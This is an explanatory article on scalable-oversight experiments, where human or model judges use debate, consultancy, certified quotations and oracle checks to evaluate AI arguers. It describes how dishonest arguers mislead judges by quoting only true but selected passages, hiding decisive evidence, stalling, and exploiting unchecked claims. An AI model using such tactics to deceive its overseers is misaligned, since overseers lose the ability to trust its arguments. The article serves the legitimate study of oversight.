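# Verification tools for human judges of AI arguments

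## The judge's task and how experiments measure it

Scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research, studies how people or weaker AI models can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Many of its experiments put a person in the role of judge. An arguer, either an AI system or a person playing one, defends an answer to a question that the judge could not settle alone, and the judge decides whether to accept it. A verification tool is anything that lets the judge test a claim without relying on the arguer's word, such as software that checks a quotation against its source or a program that the judge can run.

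In one case from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the science fiction story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had not read the story and had two answers to choose from: Pashkov wants a scapegoat for his own plans, or he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. A single arguer defended the second answer and quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." Software had confirmed that the quotation was genuine.

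This judge was wary, and over eleven rounds asked for the opening of the story, then its ending, and also what a dishonest arguer would cite for the other side. The judge finally chose the second answer at 60% confidence, adding that evidence might be hidden. In the story, Pashkov pockets an invoice that belongs to the Cubans and later plants it in a stolen car, so that they take the blame for his operation. The arguer had quoted the lines about pocketing the invoice, and a passage that begins about thirty words after Pashkov plants it, but had hidden the sentence about the planting itself. When two arguers defended the opposing answers before another judge, one of them quoted that sentence, and that judge reached the right answer in three rounds with 99% confidence. Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts because they were striking, so the pair illustrates one way a judge can fail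 but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### Why people judge what they cannot fully evaluate

Much of the need for verification tools comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this process teaches the model to sound truthful. Laboratories face the same difficulty when they evaluate a finished model, as do professionals when they sign off on code or advice that an AI system drafted.

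*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise when others are done well even if they cannot perform them, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. For a third kind of task, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the person to see. An assistant could point them out, but its criticism may also have flaws, which would need criticism in turn. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of deciding whether an injury is medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law.

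A fluent argument can be wrong without any intention to deceive. Irving and Askell pointed out that a system that learns from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best, and can still arrive at answers that are wrong in ways nobody notices. The Pashkov case shows that a wrong argument can also consist entirely of true statements, so that the judge would need to see something else to detect the error. Length can hide an error too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which the dishonest side built chains of argument so long that the honest side could find no short rebuttal.

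### Debate, consultancy and the origin of the experiments

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two arguers receive a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to test. In their version, the arguers choose their own answers and may agree, but most later experiments assign opposing answers so that exactly one side is right.

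They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Let *H* be a judge who can carry out any quick check. Alone, *H* can settle only questions that such a check answers directly. With one arguer, *H* can settle any question *q* for which some short proof *x* passes the check, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). With an opponent, the proof must also survive every reply *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), and each further round extends what the same judge can decide. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect play lets *H* settle everything that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, a class called PSPACE.

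Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For a range of a billion numbers, about thirty such steps narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and this one check, which settles the dispute because Bob, who had every reason to find the lie, chose where to check. The argument also assumes flawless players and a judge who makes no mistake at the last step, and Irving and colleagues presented it only as an analogy.

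Their one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they took turns revealing. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time; when the programs chose the six, the honest program won on 88.9% of images. That figure fell to 74.4% if the dishonest program did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules of the game were the cause. The programs could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. The revealed pixels were indisputable, but they could not prove that a stroke was absent. Similarly, a genuine quotation cannot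 prove that something is absent from its source.

Irving and Askell then argued that researchers could test debate before AI systems were able to debate in ordinary language, by having people play all the parts. They set four conditions for a useful test: the experimenters know the true answer, the false answer is plausible, the arguers know more than the judge, and the judge can check at least some facts. Debate is pointless without the last condition. For example, if two people have seen how a coin landed and the judge never will, the judge can't tell which of them is right. Irving and Askell expected debate to help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it. In one of their own informal trials, a layperson misunderstood the question and picked the lying computer scientist over the honest one. The honest one never corrected the mistake because they couldn't tell what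 the judge was thinking. In the next trial, the judge was allowed to ask questions.

Most of the experiments that followed create an information asymmetry by letting the arguers read a source that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The source gives experimenters a true answer to score against, but a judge who copes with a hidden source may not cope with an arguer who reasons better. Reading-comprehension studies disagreed about whether debate helps partly because some let judges skim the story and others hid it completely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden source and instead had a strong model argue about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about.

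To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single arguer defends one answer. They usually assign that answer at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge hears from one expert they cannot trust and nobody objects. In open consultancy, the arguer chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. A judge who always believes an open consultant is as accurate as the AI, whereas always believing a consultant with a randomly assigned answer gives 50% accuracy.

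### Four tools and four questions

Four kinds of tool recur in this research: certified quotations, running code and tests, web search by the judge or by an AI assistant, and cross-examination. They are used in very different ways, but the same questions apply to each.

Different checks certify different things. Certifying a quotation confirms its wording, but not its context or relevance. A passed test shows that a program gave the expected result on the inputs that someone tried. A search can show that a page makes a claim, but this doesn't establish that the claim is true. Cross-examination mostly tests whether an arguer's statements are consistent with each other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

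Who chooses what is checked matters at least as much. In the Pashkov case, the consultant chose every quotation until the judge began asking for particular passages, and the judge did not know which passage to ask for. In the prime-counting game, the opponent chooses what is checked. A judge who searches the web chooses the query, but the query is often about a claim that the arguer chose to make.

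Every judge has a check budget, a limit on how many claims they can check or how long they can spend checking. Michael and colleagues built one into their rules. A debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn and a consultant 500, and each further round lowered the judge's score. When the budget is tight, most claims go unchecked, and the judge has to decide what to infer from that.

Verification tools also differ in how often they err. Software that compares two strings of text rarely makes mistakes, but a test can contain the wrong expected result, and a web page can repeat the error the judge is trying to catch.

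### What the experiments measure

Accuracy, the share of questions that judges get right, means little without a comparison. Experiments usually compare it with the accuracy of judges who work without help. A stricter comparison is with deference, the score a judge would get by accepting the AI's answer every time. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Their accuracy rose from 55% alone to 71% after the conversation, but this was still four points below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's direct answers. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published protocol that had given human judges an advantage over open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

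Judges' prior beliefs can also distort the results. Carro and colleagues therefore asked judges for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the arguments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

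An overall figure can also hide harm. In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and judges see its answers first without a tool and then with it.

| | Judged correctly when the AI is right (80) | Judged correctly when the AI is wrong (20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the tool | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Judge with the tool | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Accepting every answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

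The tool raises accuracy by ten points and makes the judge more accurate than deference would. But the judge also accepts more wrong answers as right, and these false positives rise from 8 to 14 out of 20. This is over-reliance, because when the help is wrong, the judge does worse with it than without it. The benefit also depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the tool raises accuracy by *g* on right answers and lowers it by *l* on wrong ones, overall accuracy changes by *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. Here *g* is 0.20 and *l* is 0.30, so the tool helps only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. In a consultancy experiment, where half the answers are wrong, the same tool would lower accuracy from 67.5% to 62.5%.

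Careful studies report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their accuracy improved no more overall than that of the other participants, but they were more accurate when the model was wrong. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the model was wrong on only one question in four. Consultancy experiments that randomly assign which answer the AI defends avoid this shortage of wrong answers, since the AI defends the wrong answer about as often as the right one.

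Calibration is the match between how sure judges say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence on many questions is right on about 80% of them. False confidence is a rise in certainty without a rise in accuracy. Michael and colleagues grouped judgments by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. To encourage honest reports, they scored each judge by log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who says 50% without any extra rounds scores −1. The judge whom the consultant misled about Pashkov scored roughly −1.8 after ten extra rounds.

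Probability scores also need to be split by whether the model was right. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who did not see both sides' arguments had better probability scores than those who did, largely because they deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

Two biases make judges more likely to defer in this way. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Hiding the AI's answer until the judge has finished checking might weaken both biases. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, because someone checking whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share its makers' goals already knows what the model claims.

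## What a check is worth, and why a few checks can hurt

To see how far a judge misreads a check, we need to know what the check would be worth to an unbiased judge, who would apply Bayes' rule. That judge multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

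### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose a judge thinks an arguer is as likely to be honest as dishonest, so the odds are 1 to 1. An honest arguer's assertions are true 90% of the time and a dishonest arguer's 60% of the time. The judge picks one assertion at random and checks it. If it proves true, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the judge's belief that the arguer is honest rises to 60%. If it proves false, the ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the belief falls to 20%.

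A failed check lowers the judge's belief that the arguer is honest from 50% to 20%, while a passed check raises it only to 60%, because dishonest arguers often tell the truth and honest ones seldom assert something false. Passes are more common, so the judge's average belief after the check is still 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). But the check makes the judge more accurate. A judge who trusts the arguer after a pass and distrusts it after a failure is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses. With five random checks, a judge who trusts the arguer if at least four pass is right 79% of the time.

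A check is worth less when the dishonest arguer lies less often. If 85% of its assertions are true, a passed check moves the judge's confidence only from 50% to 51%. An arguer who says nothing false, like the consultant in the Pashkov case, passes every check.

When the arguer chooses which assertion the judge checks, either kind of arguer can offer a true one, so every check passes. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the judge should stay at 50%. A judge who overlooks this and still multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each pass reaches 60% after one pass and 88% after five, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6. This judge is still right only half the time, no more often than someone who checked nothing. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, without the charge for extra rounds, a judge who always reports 88% averages about −1.6, whereas one who always reports 50% scores −1.

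All five checks in this example gave correct results, but the judge was wrong about how the assertions were chosen for checking. The judge can make a pass informative again by requiring the arguer to state all its assertions first and then drawing one at random to check.

### What a judge can infer from silence

Economists study a similar problem called verifiable disclosure, in which an informed party can show or withhold evidence but cannot forge it. An arguer with certified quotations is in this position. The classic argument, usually credited to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), is that a judge can count a party's failure to show evidence against them.

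Suppose an arguer holds a document that supports its answer with a strength from 1 to 10. If the judge assumed that any undisclosed document had the average strength, 5.5, every arguer with a 6 or higher would disclose theirs. Undisclosed documents would then range from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so arguers with a 4 or 5 would also do better by disclosing. This repeats until only an arguer with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure. A judge who understands this can treat silence as a sign of the worst case, so the arguer gains nothing by hiding a document.

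The argument requires the judge to know that the document exists, that the arguer has it, and that the arguer could show it without giving anything up. These conditions often fail in oversight experiments. The judge in the Pashkov case did not know that the story contained a sentence about planting the invoice. A debater with 250 characters per turn must leave out almost everything, so an omission may mean only that the debater ran out of space.

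Competition can make up for some of this. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition between informed parties can reduce or remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication, if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In some other settings, competition works only if the decision-maker is a sophisticated sceptic. Debate creates opposed interests by making the game zero-sum. The judge doesn't have to know which passage to ask for, because one of the debaters gains by quoting it. But that debater must still find the passage and have room to quote it, and the judge must see why it matters.

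### The best use of a single check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) asked how a judge who can check only one fact should use that check. In their model, the arguer always wants the judge to say yes, and the judge cannot punish a lie. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker's average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one of the former employers.

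Suppose each of a worker's two jobs has a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and the worker deserves the position if the scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the worker says, checks the first job and hires if its score is at least 1/2 makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the worker can instead choose which job the employer checks, every worker will choose the one with the higher score, so the employer should require a score higher than 1/2.

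If the bar *z* is at least 1/2, the chance that the employer rejects a deserving worker because both scores fall below *z* is (2*z* − 1)²/2. The chance that the employer hires an undeserving worker because one score is above *z* is (1 − *z*)². With the bar at 1/2, the total chance of error is still a quarter, so letting the worker choose gains nothing. Raising the bar to 2/3 lowers the total to 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no other rule does better.

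Evidence chosen by the arguer can therefore be useful if a weak arguer would have trouble producing it. In the earlier example, a dishonest arguer could always find a true assertion, so a pass gave the judge no information, but here many undeserving workers have no job with a score above 2/3. *Selected Facts*, which models an arguer who chooses which fact to reveal, finds that the arguer does not always choose the strongest fact in its favour, so the judge must also allow that it may be understating its case.

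For some questions, the judge should choose what to check at random. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a judge who can investigate only one of two witnesses, and a lawyer who claims that the witnesses contradict each other. Either testimony alone gives no information about whether the two differ. The judge's best strategy is to ask the lawyer what both witnesses say and then investigate one at random, which exposes a false account half the time. If each witness could have said any of three things, the expected total of wrong decisions across the nine possible cases is 1.5 under this rule, compared with 2 under the best rule without a random draw.

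Glazer and Rubinstein also proved a limit on what one check can do. It applies to any three cases where the judge should say yes in one and no in the other two, and each "no" case differs from the "yes" case in only one of the two facts. Under any rule, the judge's probabilities of error in the three cases add up to at least 1, because both undeserving arguers can imitate the deserving one, and a judge who can check only one fact cannot expose both. One check still has considerable value, since with two facts a judge who follows the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time, however the cases are distributed.

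### Checks inside a debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a debate in which the world is a long list of features. Both debaters know all the features, each reveals *N* of them, and the judge can run one experiment to verify any single feature. This one check is enough to stop the debaters from lying about features, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would test it. The judge may therefore never have to run the experiment.

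Irving and colleagues observed something similar in informal games between people. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and described it to a judge who could not see it. Each player could reveal one pixel to the judge. If one player misdescribed the colour of a pixel, the other could reveal it and win, so a player who let a claim stand was admitting it was true. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, although they ran no formal trial.

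But a judge who hears only true statements can still reach the wrong verdict. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, the same mistake that took the judge to 88% in the earlier example. The judge gets the answer right if it depends on at most *N* features, because the honest debater can reveal them all, but if it depends on even one more, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

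In some debates, one side is harder to defend than the other. Suppose an answer is true only if ten independent facts all hold, and the judge gives each fact a 50% chance of being true. An honest debater who establishes five of them raises the judge's belief in the answer only from about 0.1% to 3%. The judge still thinks the answer is probably false, so the dishonest debater can win just by talking about something else.

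A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe a function with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. When the dishonest debater mentions the problem, the judge rejects the true answer, and the honest debater must use a turn to point out the fix. In an everyday example invented by Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which seems better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. Each statement reverses the verdict, so a judge who runs out of patience sides with whoever spoke last.

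Kovařík and Carey conclude from this that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the outcome substantially, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Debate is more predictable when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because each one then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Suppose the honest side has six arguments that each double the odds in its favour, and the dishonest side has two that each halve them. All eight give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If each side may present only two, the arguments cancel out and the judge stays at 50%. With four each, the dishonest side runs out of good arguments and the judge reaches 80%. The error depends on how much evidence each side has left to present, and a tight limit helps the side with less evidence.

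In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, across the question and the debate, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Their main method resembles the prime-counting game. Alice writes out every step of a computation, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob either accepts the result or points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob points to, then Alice's value for that step and its two inputs.

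For a computation of *s* steps, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Most of these bits give the location of the alleged error, and the judge tests only one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems debate can decide efficiently are essentially those a judge can decide with a number of queries proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. They put the requirement for a million-bit question at around 20 queries. Choosing at random what to read saves the judge almost no queries, since any question whose answer depends on all *n* bits still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3.

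These results assume debaters with unlimited ability and an honest side that makes no mistakes. An extension of the first example shows how much the second assumption matters. Suppose the arguer makes ten assertions, and an opponent who knows which are false chooses the one that the judge checks. A dishonest arguer, with 60% of its assertions true, makes at least one false assertion in 99.4% of such lists. If honest arguers never err, a judge who trusts only arguers who pass this single check is right 99.7% of the time. If honest arguers err on 10% of their assertions, the opponent can find a mistake in 65% of their lists, and the judge's accuracy drops to 67%, hardly better than the 65% from one random check.

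In a computation, a single wrong step can invalidate the result, so the debate is decided once the opponent finds one. In an ordinary argument, the judge must also decide whether the mistake affects the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited ability and human judgments about values among the problems their theory leaves open. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgments as an oracle, which answers yes or no to each question, and looks for debate protocols that solve broad classes of problems with few such questions.

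### Letting the arguers choose the pixels

Experiments with images isolate the effect of selection, because the judge sees only true fragments chosen by the arguers. In the handwritten-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, debate's gain over random pixels was large even when the judge saw four pixels instead of six. The judge was 48.2% accurate with random pixels. In debate, the honest program won on 85.2% of images when its opponent had to commit to one false digit in advance, and on 59.7% without that commitment.

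The order of play mattered too. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest program won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. With commitment, the gap shrank from about 17 points to 3. The honest side also did worst in the debates where order mattered most, which fits the warning sign Kovařík and Carey later proposed.

The judge in that experiment had learned to read digits from random pixels, and a single arguer never chose all the pixels. A group of researchers addressed both limitations in 2026. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed four to the judge, a small image classifier. A consultant named a class for the image, such as a digit or a type of clothing, and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The researchers did not assign answers, so the arguer named whichever class it could best defend. They measured how often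 that class was correct on six sets of images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, three of them altered to remove simple visual cues.

The first judges had trained on random cells. On the altered digits, an arguer that named the class with the most support across all possible selections was right 94.7% of the time. A consultant that searched for the single most convincing selection was right only 72.0% of the time, because it could find rare combinations of cells that made a false class look certain. When an opponent chose half the cells, accuracy was about 93%. Across the six sets, consultants named the true class less often as they became better at choosing cells, by 3 to 23 points, while accuracy under debate stayed close to its starting level. The opponent mostly prevented the harm that a skilled consultant could do, since even at its best, debate beat random selection by less than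 three points.

The researchers then trained judges on the selections the arguers made and showed them which class the arguer had named. Most of debate's advantage disappeared. On the unaltered digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%, and no form of debate beat consultancy by a meaningful margin on any set. On the altered clothing images, consultancy rose from 50.6% with an untrained judge to 75.5% with a trained one. Part of that rise may have come from a weaker consultant, because it tried only 1,296 selections against the trained judge but all 58,905 against the untrained one.

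The trained judges had learned to believe the arguer most of the time while penalising false claims often enough that honesty was usually the better strategy. To learn this, they needed thousands of images with known answers, which are not available for the questions where people most need help. The images are also unusually easy to judge from a small sample. Four random cells reveal a good deal about a digit, whereas a few random lines of a book would rarely settle a question about its plot.

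### When a few questions made judges worse

Another experiment from 2026 let the judge choose what to check. One researcher used a language model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, including their political systems and histories, and 106 questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy relative to its rival's. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the alliance had to develop its own iron production while its rival lost toll revenue.

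Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the descriptions and debated each question for three rounds. The judge saw only the debate. It could then ask an oracle, a third copy of the same model with access to the description, whether the text supported specific claims. The oracle was supposed to answer yes, no, or that the text did not address the point. The researcher ran three debates per question, which gave 318 judgments for each of the smaller budgets of oracle questions. The researcher used both the 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model as judges.

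| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest debater's wins, larger judge | Dishonest debater's wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 judgments) | not tested |

Asking the oracle one question raised the larger judge's errors from 6 to 28 out of 318. The smaller judge's errors rose from 59 to 68, an increase small enough that chance could explain it. Both judges did worst with two questions, and with five they were still less accurate than with none.

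To find the cause, the researcher read the cases that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these cases involved a question about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, which the oracle rejected. For example, one judge asked whether a state had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it, so the oracle should have answered that the text did not address the point. Instead, it answered no, which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

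The smaller judge usually failed in a different way. In about 80% of its new errors, it asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. This resembles the five passed checks that took a judge to 88%, except that here the judge chose what to check. This choice did not help, because the judge chose from statements the dishonest debater had supplied and did not consider whether they were relevant.

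The oracle's mistakes account for much of the larger judge's decline, but the judge also gave the oracle's answers too much weight. In the example at the start, a failed check divides the odds by four, and the judge's belief falls from 50% to 20%. If the checker is wrong one time in five, the belief should fall only to 37%. The larger judge also started well above 50%, since it was right 98.1% of the time without any questions, or odds of about 52 to 1. Dividing those odds by four still leaves about 13 to 1 in favour of the original verdict, so one rejected detail should rarely have been enough to overturn it.

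A judge with so few errors to correct could gain at most 1.9 points from the oracle and could lose far more by misreading it. A judge who starts near 50%, as in many of the studies with people, could gain more from checks. But the smaller judge had 59 errors to correct and still did no better with the oracle's help. Both judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would make the same mistakes.

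The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that thorough checking solves the problem. The researcher tested that limit on only 39 judgments, and at the larger judge's error rate with no questions, we would expect less than one mistake in 39 judgments.

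## Certified quotations from a source the judge cannot read

The oracle in the last experiment sometimes rejected true claims, a mistake that software for certifying quotations rarely makes. Two large experiments with human judges relied on such software, one with people arguing and the other with AI models.

### How the software matches quotations

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, an arguer selected a passage of the story and the judge saw it highlighted in yellow. A panel beside the transcript showed all the quotations so far in story order, so the judge could see how they fitted together. Anything the arguer typed by hand had no highlight, even if it was accurate. In the Pashkov consultancy, the consultant typed out long stretches of dialogue until the judge refused to accept any more.

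*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a similar tool. When a model marks a passage as a quotation, the software searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees the passage tagged as verified if there is a match and as unverified if there isn't. Judges were told to trust only verified passages. The software does not check unmarked quotations.

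Certified quotations stop an arguer from passing off invented text as genuine. Without them, a judge who knows a story only from the debate could not tell its real plot from one the arguer made up, and an honest opponent could only contradict the invention. Khan and colleagues therefore expect useful forms of debate to depend on evidence the judge can verify.

Certifying a quotation confirms only that the quoted words appear in the source. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain had sold the map", an arguer can quote "the captain had sold the map" and the software will certify it. Software that ignores punctuation will also certify a question quoted as a statement. Nor does a match show whether the words are the narrator's or a character's, which matters because characters sometimes lie.

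In an invented example, a judge has to decide whether Mara left the colony because she had given up on it or because she was going to fetch medicine. One arguer quotes what she told the guard at the gate: "I'm done with this place." The other quotes the narrator: "She read the list of medicines again as the shuttle lifted." Both quotations are accurate. A sentence elsewhere in the story shows that Mara lied to the guard because he would have sealed the gate if he had known about the sickness. Unless someone quotes that sentence, a judge who sees only the first quotation will probably choose the wrong answer, and one who sees both has to guess which matters more.

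The same passage can even support both sides. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from its data. The question was what an alien ship cared about most. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. Both arguers quoted the ship's plea that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The arguer for the correct answer added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That point matters most, but no quotation can prove it. The judges could look through the story themselves. If it had been hidden, they would have had to take the arguer's word or notice that the opponent never quoted a line about a bounty hunter.

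### People arguing about a hidden story

People played every role in the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, and all nineteen participants served as both arguers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied legal argument.

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. They kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. They also removed questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences, because a single quotation might have settled them. Each judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. In 91% of debates, judges gave each answer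 a probability of between 45% and 55% before the arguments began, so they started with almost no useful knowledge.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. They then took turns, and the judge could comment after each round or end the debate. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn and a consultant up to 1,500, including quotations. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters in a round, so two debaters together could reveal up to about 1.8% of the story.

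The penalty for extra rounds was small enough that a judge who was 90% sure gained by continuing if another round was likely to make them 92% sure. The debaters' scores depended only on the judge's final probability for their answer. Michael and colleagues did not penalize debaters for length, because a debater who expected to lose might then have tried to lose quickly.

Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0.

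Judges in consultancies saw more of the story than judges in debates but did worse. Consultants revealed 5.8% of it on average, or about 1,600 characters, while pairs of debaters revealed 3.5%, or about 970. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed more quotations because judges had no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

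Consultancy also produced false confidence. Judges averaged −1.24 points in consultancies, compared with −0.89 in debates, although they could have scored −1 by answering 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of the low consultancy score. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% would average about −0.83 before the penalty, so the actual judges must often have been confident when they were wrong. Dishonest consultants persuaded them to accept the wrong answer 40% of the time.

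Michael and colleagues then read the transcripts of the wrong verdicts and labelled each with every cause that applied. Each protocol had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough.

In about thirteen of the failed consultancies (52%), the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence. The Pashkov case failed this way, and such failures should become more common as consultants get better at hiding evidence or as the source gets longer.

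In 46% of the failed debates, or about eleven, the honest debater left out an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. Michael and colleagues point out that a rule requiring one more round in both situations could prevent this last mistake. The honest debater's omissions are harder to prevent because they depend on skill at searching the source.

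The comparison between debate and consultancy has weaknesses. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed in between. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and remained so when they adjusted for differences in judges' skill (*p* = 0.049). The participants were also unusually well suited to the task. The two best judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates.

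When GPT-4 replaced the human arguers, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Perhaps its lies were unconvincing enough for judges to notice, while an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts.

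### AI arguers selected for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and made it more persuasive without retraining it. At each turn the model wrote sixteen candidate arguments. A second copy, which had not read the story, estimated how likely each one was to convince a judge, and the arguer used the one rated highest. In each of three rounds, a debater could write 150 words and a consultant could write 300, so judges read about the same amount in both protocols.

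Khan and colleagues had 21 people judge 47 questions from QuALITY, for a total of 953 verdicts. The judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In debates where they read a finished transcript, verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

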